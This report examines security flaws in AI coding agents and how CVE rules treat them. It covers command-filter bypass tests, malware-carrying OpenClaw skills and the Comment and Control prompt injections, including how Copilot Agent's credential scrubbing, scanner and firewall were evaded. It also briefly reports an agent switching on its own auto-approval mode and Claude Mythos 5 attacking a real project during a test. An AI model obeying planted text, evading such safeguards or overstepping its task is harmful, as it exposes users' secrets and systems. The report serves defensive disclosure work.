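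Continue did better because it asks a person about anything it can't interpret. It splits a command the way the shell would, examines any commands nested inside it, and asks for approval if the command contains variables or sends data to a program that could run it as code. It always blocks a short list of destructive commands. None of 21 disguised commands passed without a prompt, and none of 24 attacks succeeded in live tests in the default mode.

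In the automatic mode of Continue's command-line version, 18 of the same 24 attacks ran or would have run. This mode ignores requests for approval, so the only remaining protection was the list of blocked commands, which stopped the other six. Most of Continue's protection in these tests therefore came from the person answering the prompts.

### Skills that carry malware

People can download skills for OpenClaw from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Some skills include scripts, and OpenClaw puts a skill's written instructions in the model's context window. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not check downloaded skills for a signature or mark their text as coming from a stranger. The model therefore received the skill's instructions in the same way as the owner's.

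One skill on ClawHub was presented as a tool for retrieving data from Yahoo Finance. Its instructions listed an extra program as a requirement and gave a download location for Windows and a command to run on a Mac. The agent passed these instructions on to its owner, who would install the attacker's program if they trusted it. The skill had no financial functions. It also contained no malicious code for a scanner to find, because that code was on other websites, partly encrypted.

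Suwansathit and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack ran "entirely within the LLM context", but in their step-by-step account the owner runs the program outside OpenClaw. The command policy couldn't prevent this because it checks only commands that the agent runs. Tricking a person into running a program is an old method of attack. Here the trick was delivered through the agent, and the owner could have refused.

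Such skills were common. Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%, and that later reports raised the total to 1,184. The investigation had widened by then, so the share of malicious skills may not have grown.

The number of skills flagged as malicious depends heavily on the scanner. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that ran three scanners on 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. More than 80% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three. Disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things, such as known malware or risky instructions. But a marketplace that relies on a single scanner will probably miss many malicious skills or block many harmless ones.

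A malicious skill is not in itself a flaw in OpenClaw's code, and somebody reported the finance skill as an ordinary GitHub issue. The 28 advisories in this category include some about flaws in how OpenClaw installs skills and plugins. One of these flaws, rated critical, let a plugin write files outside its own folder during installation.

### What users and developers report

Advisories cover flaws that somebody found in the code and the project agreed to publish. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied people's complaints instead. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues with a security label, and kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described a specific concern. They labelled each concern with weakness types from the CWE list, assigning 521 labels across 59 types.

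| Category | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Access control | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 18.4% |
| Injection | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, including skills | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected passwords and keys | 6.7% |
| Network | 4.2% |
| Excessive use of resources | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 3.5% |

Access is also the largest problem in the advisories, where the gateway and the channels together account for just over half. But the complaints include problems that an advisory would rarely mention. One user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours. Another post warned that owners had left more than 900 gateways open to the internet.

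The percentages are weighted towards Reddit, which supplies 63% of the labels because its posts have about two each, while the GitHub issues have about one. A label doesn't mean that a flaw exists, because Akhond and colleagues did not reproduce the problems, and some posts describe a fear or a badly configured installation.

Akhond and colleagues may also have missed many posts, because two language models did the first selection. A manual check of 200 posts that both models had rejected found no mistakes, but the error rate could still be up to 1.5% at 95% confidence. Among 20,000 rejected posts, that would be about 300 missed posts, nearly twice as many as the study kept. The researchers therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

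The Reddit comments contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. The most common were restricting what the agent can access (27%) and isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%). Akhond and colleagues thought users were making up for safeguards that OpenClaw lacked or left turned off. However, some safeguards are on by default. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a normal installation accepts only local connections to the gateway, and most channels answer unknown senders with a pairing code instead of processing their messages.

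### Why the context window accounts for only 2.3%

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, where prompt injection takes effect. The project's reporting rules exclude most prompt injection from the count, so the low number is not evidence that it is a minor problem for OpenClaw.

Around version 2026.2.22, in the middle of the study period, OpenClaw's security policy listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope. It also excluded gateways exposed to the public internet, which helps explain why those appear on Reddit. The more precise guide from May lists "prompt-injection-only chains" among the reports that maintainers usually close without action, unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. OpenClaw still had this rule in September.

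The project does not deny the danger. Its guide states that prompt injection "is not solved" and advises owners to assume that attackers can manipulate the model. Maintainers can fix a faulty allowlist, but they can't fix a model that sometimes obeys a stranger's email, so they reserve advisories for protections that failed. (Whether each OpenClaw advisory should also have a CVE identifier is a separate dispute.)

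The context-window advisories that do exist mostly describe code that put outside text in a more trusted position than it should have had. In one case, OpenClaw added a Slack channel's description to the system prompt, so anyone who could edit the description could add instructions to the prompt. Others involved error logs and the names of linked resources and folders. Each flaw was in a specific line of code that could be corrected.

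In a related flaw, OpenClaw stored messages from one agent to another as if the user had written them. The developers now record where each message came from. The code that saves memories enforces a rule to skip messages from other agents. However, the model only receives a short note that the message came from another session, and can still treat the message as an instruction.

Injection also plays a part in flaws that the study's method would assign to other parts of OpenClaw. GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), published in May and therefore outside the 470, concerns a tool that lets the agent change OpenClaw's settings. Developers kept a list by hand of settings the model must not change, but they added new settings without updating it. Since the fix, the model can change only a few named settings. OSV rates the flaw high even though only the owner's agent can use the tool, because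 the model "is not a trusted principal".

A closely related advisory, CVE-2026-45001, explicitly mentions injection. According to Rapid7, a security company, a prompt-injected model could permanently change the rules for the sandbox and the gateway's login. GitLab describes this as a bypass of the guard between the model and the owner. The attack would begin in the context window, but the flaw the developers could fix was in the guard.

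If the reporting rules meant that context-window flaws became advisories at one-tenth the rate of other flaws, equal treatment would have produced 110 context-window advisories instead of 11, or 19% of the new total. Nobody has measured the real ratio. Even a corrected share would be based on the number of flaws, not the number of attacks. One way of misleading the model may work against every installation, while a bug in the Nextcloud adapter affects only people who use Nextcloud.

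## Which agent failures count as vulnerabilities and can receive a CVE

OpenClaw's maintainers publish an advisory only when a protection has failed, so most reports of prompt injection don't lead to one. Every CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) must follow the same rules for assigning CVE identifiers, but the rules leave a lot to each CNA's judgement, so one company may assign a CVE to a kind of agent failure when another would not.

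### The definition and the tests for assignment

The first half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability requires an exploitable weakness in a product. The second half is broader and covers any "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. These behaviors can include a model's tendency to obey planted text, which no single line of code produces. Few developers write down that a stranger's email must not control the user's mailbox, but users expect this, so it can count as an implicit policy.

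A flaw can meet the definition and still go without an identifier. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, a CNA should assign one if it:

- has reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists,
- knows that the vulnerability is public or expects it to become so, and
- has the product within its agreed scope.

A CNA should also publish a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their own risk. In these rules, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" marks an obligation, and most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations. If a CNA can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign the identifier so that people can refer to the problem they disagree about.

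A CNA must not decide whether to assign a CVE solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or machine learning. A company that refused every CVE request about AI would break this rule, but not one that refused a request because the behaviour had no security impact.

The CNA with the most suitable scope, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a CVE identifier. If a flaw is public and the maker refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier, so the maker's own policy is not final. While a flaw is private, a reporter who disagrees with the maker's decision that it is not a vulnerability has to use the program's dispute procedure.

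### Filters, defaults and hosted services

Many attacks on agents bypass a filter, and the CVE Program changed its rule on such bypasses in August. The 2024 version excluded attacks that bypass detection unless, for example, the product claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The current version excludes bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detection and mitigation techniques, except, for example, when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

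A classifier for prompt injection is inherently imperfect, so an email getting past one does not by itself count as a vulnerability. If the email then makes the agent leak data, the leak can still count. The exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques is harder to apply because the rules don't set a threshold. Of the command filters that Adversa AI tested, opencode's missed every disguised command and looks fundamentally ineffective, while Cline's stricter setting looks merely imperfect.

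The rule on unsafe defaults also became more detailed. The 2024 version was one sentence instructing CNAs to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. CNAs should now do so if a default causes surprising behaviour or enables direct exploitation, but they may exclude defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. They should not count a well-documented risk as a vulnerability if an authorised user chose to take it by changing a setting. A user makes such a choice by turning on an agent's automatic approval mode, but not when the agent itself turns the mode on after reading a malicious file, as GitHub Copilot could.

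Hosted services are eligible for CVEs. If a record covers only products that exist solely as fully hosted services, the CNA must tag it accordingly. But a CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody has disclosed or intends to disclose. A company can therefore avoid a CVE by fixing its own servers and saying nothing, as long as the person who reported the flaw also stays silent. The program recommends disclosing flaws that could cause significant harm but does not require it.

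### Whether the flaw belongs to the model or the application

Suppose an agent follows instructions in a stranger's email and sends out a contract. The flaw could be in the language model that followed the instructions, or in the application that gave the model both the email and the ability to send documents. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that such flaws are in the application. It describes models as mathematical systems stored in static files, and says the real vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses them.

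NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model that an identifier would help users fix it. It answers no to both in almost all cases. The table gives its reasoning for five kinds of attack.

| Attack | Where NVIDIA places the fault |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it repeatedly | The application, for allowing unrestricted queries or giving overly detailed output |
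| Recovering private training data | The surrounding system, which should add protections such as query monitoring |
| Jailbreaks and other adversarial inputs | The application, for failing to detect or limit them |
| Malicious code that runs when a model file loads | The file format or the framework that loads it |
| Poisoned training data | Usually the supply chain, though a deliberately backdoored model may deserve a CVE |

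NVIDIA supports this by pointing to SQL injection, where the fault lies with the website that passed on a visitor's text, not with the database that ran it. The comparison is imperfect because, as David C pointed out, developers can fix the problem completely with a database but not with a model. But an application's developer can still choose which tools the model gets and which text reaches it. If the application's flaw has a CVE identifier, users can learn from it which version has the better limits.

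NVIDIA's claim that these weaknesses belong to machine learning as a whole is less convincing. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 resisted browser attacks far better than Opus 4.8, so users could reduce their risk by changing models, much as they would by installing a patch. It would still be hard to write a CVE record for this improvement, because records should identify the fixed versions of a product, and Opus 5 reduces the weakness without eliminating it.

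NVIDIA also describes the CVE definition too narrowly. In its summary, a vulnerability must violate a "guarantee" of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the definition requires no guarantee. Developers almost never guarantee how a model will behave, so NVIDIA's wording would exclude nearly all model behaviour before anyone considered the harm. NVIDIA makes frameworks as well as models, so it may benefit less from this position than it might seem. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, notes that flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server received ordinary CVEs.

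The CVE rules provide a better argument for NVIDIA's conclusion. When one product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, the CNA has to consider whether that functionality can be used securely. If it can, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. Otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. A language model that can't be trusted with a stranger's email can still be used safely where it has no private data or powerful tools, so under this rule the identifiers go to the applications that gave the model too much access.

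### A playbook that remains a draft

The CVE Program has worked on guidance for AI flaws for more than two years. In August 2024, the program's governing board discussed four topics a working group had taken up (CVE Board, 2024). The group considered ordinary vulnerabilities in AI tools straightforward. It was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, or whether a model trained for medicine and then used in business could have one. It also didn't know how to record the affected version of a service that might change every day.

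By January 2025, the group was drafting guidance for CNAs (CVE Board, 2025). It also surveyed its members on which cases deserved a CVE. The CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed", and if the program's own specialists disagree, vendors probably will too.

In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) reviewed a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's view but leaves room for exceptions. Board members wanted precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

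According to Keller, one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection should generally not receive a CVE if it only evades detection, but can if it causes a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data. The August 2026 rule on imperfect detection is consistent with this distinction.

The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook. The August rules don't mention prompt injection, and none of their listed changes is specific to AI products. The program's public work this year has concentrated on AI that finds flaws in other software, the subject of a July forum for more than 700 registered participants (CVE Program, 2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies to assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover. One condition, which would also suit agent flaws, is that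 participants should not assign a CVE if an attacker could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real-world importance.

### CWE-1427 and GitLab's private issues

Without the playbook, the best guide to what qualifies is the set of records CNAs have already accepted. Many of these cite CWE-1427, an entry for prompt injection in the list of weakness types and a subtype of CWE-77, command injection. Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. The official name describes the developer's mistake, and Common Weakness Enumeration's *CWE 1427* lists "prompt injection" as an alternative, "attack-oriented" term.

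According to the entry, a model often has no way to tell which language is malicious, even though the entry's name suggests that developers could neutralise the input properly. The entry's guidance also warns that indirect prompt injection may belong under another weakness if the mistake was to trust a third-party source. The entry therefore fits agents poorly, because most of the danger to them comes from third-party text. EchoLeak, for example, is classified under the more general CWE-74.

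GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 fits the definition easily. Software teams use GitLab to store code and discuss bugs and plans in entries called issues, which can be private. According to the record that Common Weakness Enumeration reproduces, an attacker could extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection. The attacker needed an ordinary account and some action by another user. A researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme, and GitLab, which is a CNA, reserved the identifier in April 2024. It published the record in February 2025 and told users to upgrade to one of three fixed versions.

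Marking an issue private sets an explicit security policy, and the attack violated it. Customers running their own copies of GitLab also had to install the upgrade, so they needed to know about the flaw. GitLab could assign the CVE without deciding whether the model or the application was at fault. But the CVE record doesn't explain the fix, and the detailed reports it links to require permission to read, so outsiders can't tell from the record whether GitLab restricted what the model could access or only made the model harder to fool.

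Amazon's CVE-2026-136267, published on 25 November, covers a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted coding tool. An outsider could run commands in a subscriber's development environment if the agent repeated crafted content back to the user. According to the record, the affected product is Kiro Web, but the flaw occurs in combination with particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. A CVE for an application can therefore include the model as a condition, which weakens the case for giving models their own CVEs.

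Amazon's record also resolves the Board's question about services that change every day by using dates instead of version numbers. It lists the product as affected from 18 May to 30 October 2026. However, it lacks the tag that the rules require for products that exist only as hosted services, and Kiro Web appears to be one.

In early December, the Common Weakness Enumeration's entry for CWE-1427 listed 32 vulnerabilities that cite it. This number is a poor measure of how many prompt injection flaws have CVEs. The list omits EchoLeak and includes a flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i that has nothing to do with language models. That flaw involves loading a program library from the wrong place, so IBM probably meant CWE-427, which covers this mistake. Sorting the records by content takes far more work. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of several AI agents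 to divide CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving adversarial attacks on AI.

The list also shows that CNAs interpret the definition differently. VulnCheck, a security company, assigned a CVE to the monitoring product REMS because a logged-in user could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The attacker gained no access to anyone else's data, though the instructions could help in planning further attacks. Many developers would consider this a jailbreak.

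### How vendors decide

OpenAI (2025) has one of the clearest written policies on assigning CVEs. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, which OpenAI wants people to report through separate channels. OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to security flaws in software it distributes, but not to those on its own servers. The flaw must be exploitable and important, so misconfigurations, informational findings and fixes that only add an extra layer of defence don't qualify. The policy covers flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so those its own staff find may not receive a CVE.

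The policy doesn't list prompt injection among its exclusions. An injection that makes a locally installed coding agent leak files could therefore receive a CVE, while the same attack on a hosted agent usually would not. ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, happened entirely on OpenAI's servers, so it would be excluded.

| Company | Evidence | Software that customers install | The company's own servers |
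|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written policy | Generally assigns a CVE | Generally doesn't |
| Anthropic | Agreed scope as a CNA | Within scope | Within scope |
| Microsoft | Published CVEs | Copilot in Visual Studio | EchoLeak |
| Amazon | Published CVE | No example here | Kiro Web |
| Salesforce | Published CVEs and press reports | Two coding tools | No CVE reported for SalesBleed |

Callahan reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that includes its software, services and open-source projects. A CNA's scope determines which flaws it can assign CVEs to, so Anthropic may assign them for flaws in its hosted services, but the scope doesn't commit it to doing so. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* mostly concerns flaws that Anthropic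 finds in other people's software. Outside researchers who find flaws in Anthropic's own products have to follow a separate policy.

OpenAI has a practical reason to be reluctant to assign CVE IDs to server-side flaws, since customers can't install a fix on OpenAI's servers. But customers may still need to check whether an attacker took their data while the flaw existed, and the CVE rules recommend assigning an ID when others need to assess their risk. OpenAI can follow that recommendation because its policy includes the word "generally". Refusing to assign IDs to any cloud flaw would conflict with the CVE rules' ban on deciding by type of technology alone.

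### Failures that go without a name

Keller argues that the current system leaves defenders without a shared way to track some AI flaws. Defenders use CVE identifiers to match advisories, scanner results and patches from different companies. Without them, reports about the same flaw end up in separate blogs under different labels, and scanners have nothing to check for. Keller cites seven flaws in ChatGPT that could leak personal data and says such flaws usually get no CVE because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a discrete defect. But the records for GitLab and Kiro Web show that behaviour of this kind can receive one. OpenAI's policy on its own servers is a likelier reason that the ChatGPT flaws have none.

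A change in a model's behaviour can matter for security without receiving a CVE. Opus 5.5, for example, follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models. No CVE records this, so a company whose agent runs on Opus 5.5 would have to read Anthropic's system card to find out.

Poisoned data is harder to classify. The CVE rules allow CNAs to treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as vulnerable, so Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* goes too far when it argues that attacks such as model poisoning fall outside the CVE system. A published model file with a hidden backdoor could qualify, as NVIDIA accepts. A false note in one user's agent memory isn't part of the product, so it could not receive a CVE. Any flaw would be in the code that let the agent save a stranger's claim.

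Several organisations have proposed or built alternatives. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts AI failures by the stage of development at which they occur. The security group OWASP publishes a top-ten list of risks for language models, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques. Both describe types of problem, so they can't replace a system that gives each individual flaw one name. Palo Alto Networks supports a US government plan for a centre where companies would share information about threats to AI. Keller recognises that none of the existing efforts is a universal registry.

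NVIDIA would answer such proposals by saying that most AI flaws don't need individual names. In its view, another record that a model is open to a known type of attack adds noise without telling anyone what to do. A separate registry would also divide flaws that involve both a model and ordinary code between two lists. In Semantic Kernel, the model wrote a malicious tool call and the framework ran it, but the fix was a new version of the framework. A security team that checked only a list of AI flaws might miss the update.

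A separate record would be most useful for a failure that has no fixed version, such as a model's declining resistance to attack. It could list the model's settings, the number of attempts and the success rate, for which CVE records have no standard fields. Until a registry of such records exists, Keller advises companies to keep an internal list and to expect that some entries will never have a patch. Companies would have to reduce the danger from those failures themselves, for instance by restricting the agent's tools.

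### When maintainers call a flaw intended behaviour

A CNA's decision is especially difficult when developers agree that an attack works but deny that it exposes a flaw. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) took this position in 2026 by describing a reported flaw in the protocol as intended behaviour. Many agents rely on MCP, so the dispute affects whether one CVE should cover the protocol or each vulnerable product should have its own.

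An ordinary MCP feature illustrates the disagreement. To use a tool on the same computer, an agent's software can start a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. Anyone who can change that command can run a program of their choice.

This feature is meant to start programs, which favours the maintainers' position. Any software that launches other programs becomes dangerous if strangers can edit its settings, and the application is in the best position to prevent that. AutoJack supports this argument because the attack also relied on a skipped login check, a mistake in AutoGen Studio, not in MCP.

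Critics can reply that a design is unsafe if every developer has to add the same protection independently. Some will forget, as OpenClaw's developers did when they repeated one identity-checking mistake across 13 advisories. A safer default in the protocol's shared software would protect many products at once. Even intended behaviour can meet the CVE definition, which depends on whether the behaviour allows someone to violate a security policy.

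The rule about shared functionality also applies to specifications such as MCP. A CNA can assign a single CVE to the protocol only if there is no secure way to implement it. If there is a secure way, the CNA must assign separate CVEs to the known vulnerable implementations, and if it is unsure, it should do the same. Critics therefore have a weak case against the specification as long as even a few developers can use it safely. They have a stronger case against any official software library whose default settings allow direct exploitation, because a library is a product with versions that its maintainers can fix.

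Under the rules, if a maker decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, but no similar rule covers a maker's denial. Somebody could therefore obtain a CVE over the maker's objection, and the maker could then have the record marked as disputed, with an explanation. In October 2025, CVE Board members disagreed about whether such disputes should stay open. Some wanted a group with varied perspectives to make a final decision, while others preferred to show both views and let readers judge the risk in their own setting.

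### Five cases

When a user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing instructions that its developer forbids, the user breaks a content policy but gains no access to anyone's data or systems, so a CNA should normally refuse a CVE. A CVE can be appropriate if the same trick makes a company's support agent show one customer another customer's records. The vulnerability is then the application's failure to restrict which records the agent can read for each customer.

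A flaw that lets an outsider's email make an agent send private documents to a stranger meets both parts of the definition. The product's maker should assign it a CVE if the flaw is or will become public. If the attack depended on several flaws that the maker could fix independently, each should have its own identifier. If the maker blocks only one route of attack and researchers find another, the rules let the CNA assign a new identifier or reuse the old one, so the number of CVEs a product has is not a reliable count of its problems.

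An agent's default settings may let it run commands on its owner's computer without asking, as OpenClaw's did in May. A CNA could call this default a vulnerability if it let an attacker exploit the agent directly. It could also decline because the behaviour was well documented and widely known. OpenClaw's documentation was clear, but many people installed the agent within weeks of its release, and I doubt most of them had read the security guide. I would lean towards assigning a CVE, since the rules favour assignment in unclear cases.

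A flaw in a hosted agent can receive a CVE even if the company fixes it before telling customers, because CNAs assign identifiers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists. Amazon assigned one to the Kiro Web flaw even though customers didn't need to do anything. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar flaw would usually not receive a CVE. If the researcher who found it then published the details, anyone could request one, and if OpenAI declined, a Root would have to decide.

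In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while trying to complete its user's task. The action was harmful, but nobody exploited a product to cause it, so the first half of the definition doesn't apply. The second half, which mentions behaviours that allow a policy violation, doesn't apply either, because the agent didn't need to break through any protection to reach the project. If it had escaped from a sandbox meant to keep it offline, the flaw in the sandbox could receive a CVE, whether an attacker or the agent had found it.

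## Reporting an agent flaw, from private report to public notice

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw to those who can fix it and commonly gives them 90 days before publishing the details, according to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a study co-authored at the US standards agency NIST. This procedure assumes that one party owns the faulty code, can see the fault for itself and can remove it. All three assumptions are often false for flaws in agents.

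### Whom to tell

Suppose an email agent sends a contract to a stranger after reading the stranger's message. One company trained the model, another wrote the runtime, a third supplied the connector to the mail server, and the user's employer chose the agent's permissions. Each can plausibly refer the person reporting the flaw to one of the others.

A reporter can narrow this down by changing one part at a time. If the attack still works with a different model, the runtime or the permissions are a better place for a fix than the model. If the attack stops when the reporter replaces the connector, the reporter should notify the connector's developer first. If the flaw appears with the default settings, whoever chose them is responsible for correcting it. The employer is mainly responsible if the flaw appears only after it has switched off a protection.

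*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes research by Elad Meged of Novee Security, presented in August. Meged attacked each company's coding agent in that company's own code repository, using the agent's default configuration, so none of the companies could blame a careless customer.

If several products share a flaw, the reporter has to tell each maker and should agree with all of them on one publication date. Otherwise the first company to publish reveals the attack to anyone who wants to try it on the other products.

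### Reproducing an attack that works only sometimes

A vendor usually tries to reproduce an attack before accepting a report. If the attack works only 20% of the time, five independent tries will all fail about a third of the time, and the vendor needs 14 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A vendor that cannot reproduce an attack may therefore have tried too few times.

A useful report includes the number of attempts and successes, the model and agent versions, the settings, the available tools and a full transcript. The model version is especially important for hosted services, because the company may change the model before it tests the reported flaw.

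Checking a fix takes more runs than confirming the flaw. A vendor needs about 300 runs without a success to show with 95% confidence that the attack text in a report now works less than 1% of the time, and the result covers only that wording, which an attacker can change. Evidence about the software is more durable. If a reporter shows that the agent's commands can read a password they don't need, the vendor can confirm it in one try, however the model behaves.

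### Comment and Control

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs in response to events in a code repository, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). Many projects use these jobs to start an AI agent that answers the issue or reviews the change. In a public project, strangers can write issues and pull requests. The job may also hold secrets, such as the API key for the model and a token for accessing the repository.

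On 15 April 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed that text from outsiders could lead three of these agents to reveal such secrets. Aonan Guan found the first case alone and the others with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The name is a pun on "command and control", the servers attackers usually use to direct compromised machines. This attack needed no such server because the attacker could send instructions and receive the stolen credentials through GitHub.

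The first agent, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, looks for security flaws in pull requests. Its software inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, gave the model every tool, and let the model's commands read all the secrets in the job. Guan put instructions in a title, and the agent ran the commands and posted the output in a public comment as a "security finding". An attacker could then change the title to something harmless and delete the agent's comment, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026).

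Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues. The researchers added comments that imitated a section of trusted content, and the agent posted its own API key publicly.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. The first removed credentials from the environment of the agent's commands, but the commands could still inspect other programs that held the credentials on the same machine. The second scanned outgoing code for credentials in their usual format, and the researchers avoided it by having the agent encode them. The third was a firewall that limited which sites the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent published the encoded credentials in a pull request. The attack also required someone at the project to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot. They would have had little reason to refuse, because the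 attacker's instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

These attacks threatened only some of the projects that used the agents. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository, so the attack on Anthropic's tool mainly threatened projects that had overridden this default.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Bounty | Mitigation |
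|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the warning in the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Google accepted the report | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| Copilot Agent | GitHub closed the report, then reopened it | $500 | Named no specific change, but was exploring further restrictions |

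The details of Google's change come from Guan, who gave them to SecurityWeek after publication (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). He said that Gemini's tools had not changed and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, though he had not attempted a full bypass.

The bounties have little to do with severity. Anthropic paid $4,800 for another flaw in its GitHub software, which it rated less severe, at 7.8. Security researcher RyotaK reported that flaw in January, and Anthropic fixed the core of it within four days, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*. Anthropic may have paid more for it because an attacker could have used it to tamper with software that thousands of other projects download.

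### Why the vendors published no warning

When Guan published, about six months after first reporting the Anthropic flaw in October 2025, none of the three companies had issued an advisory or assigned a CVE. None of them answered Lyons's questions. They have not explained why they didn't tell users, but their replies to Guan show how they saw the flaws.

Anthropic replied that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In the documentation, it tells users to run the tool only on trusted pull requests and recommends that a maintainer approve each run for an outside contributor. On this view, a project that lets strangers start the agent has ignored a documented limit. But Anthropic updated that warning after Guan's report, and maintainers who had already installed the tool had no reason to reread the documentation. The critical rating also suggests that Anthropic did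 not consider the problem only a user's mistake.

GitHub first called the Copilot problem a known issue without significant security risk and said it could not reproduce the attack. Guan then sent it the part of Copilot's code meant to keep these credentials from the agent, which showed that the attack defeated a protection GitHub had built. GitHub reopened the report and paid the bounty in March, but described the flaw as "a previously identified architectural limitation". That explains why GitHub learned little from the report, but it doesn't help customers, who had not known of the limitation.

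The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* attributes the missing advisories to a grey zone, in which companies see prompt injection as model behaviour and can offer only partial mitigations. If anything, a partial mitigation is a stronger reason for a warning than a full fix, because users still have to decide what to let the product do after they update it. For such flaws, it makes more sense to tie the publication date to the first useful mitigation than to a complete fix that may never arrive.

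### Who stays exposed

A project can tell GitHub Actions to use the latest version of a tool or pin it to one exact version. Security guides recommend pinning because it prevents an attacker who takes over a tool from slipping malicious code into every project that uses it. But pinning also prevents projects from receiving fixes automatically. Guan told Lyons that some users had certainly pinned a vulnerable version and might never learn of the danger.

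A project pinned to a flawed version does not receive the fix automatically, and without an advisory or a CVE it gets no automatic alert either. Careful maintainers who pin their tools and review each update are therefore the most likely to keep running the flawed version.

GitHub runs Copilot Agent on its own computers, so users receive any fix automatically and have no version to pin. But a fix does not cancel stolen credentials, and an API key usually works until its owner replaces it. Guan advises projects to check for hidden text in the issues they have already assigned to Copilot.

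Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had seen similar prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. Its researchers found a related flaw in Claude Code's GitHub software and reported it to Anthropic, which stopped the agent from reading certain system files that can expose secrets. Guan had named those files in April as a way around Anthropic's earlier fix, which blocked a single command.

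### Later flaws that received identifiers

Within months, Google and Anthropic were publishing notices for closely related flaws.

| Flaw | First public notice | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, three agents | 15 April, by the researcher | None at publication |
| Gemini CLI trusted outsiders' files and ignored command limits | 24 April, by Google | CVE-2026-12537, published 24 June |
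| Claude Code's sandbox let connections through to blocked sites | 20 May, by the researcher | None |
| Claude Code could leak data through Hugging Face | By 17 June, in GitLab's database | CVE-2026-54316, published 23 June |

Google's advisory, which OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces, came nine days after Comment and Control and covers two problems. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it trusted settings files in any project it opened, so a stranger's pull request could add settings that made the tool run code. Its automatic approval mode also ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted commands, so a planted instruction could run any command, even one the owner had not permitted.

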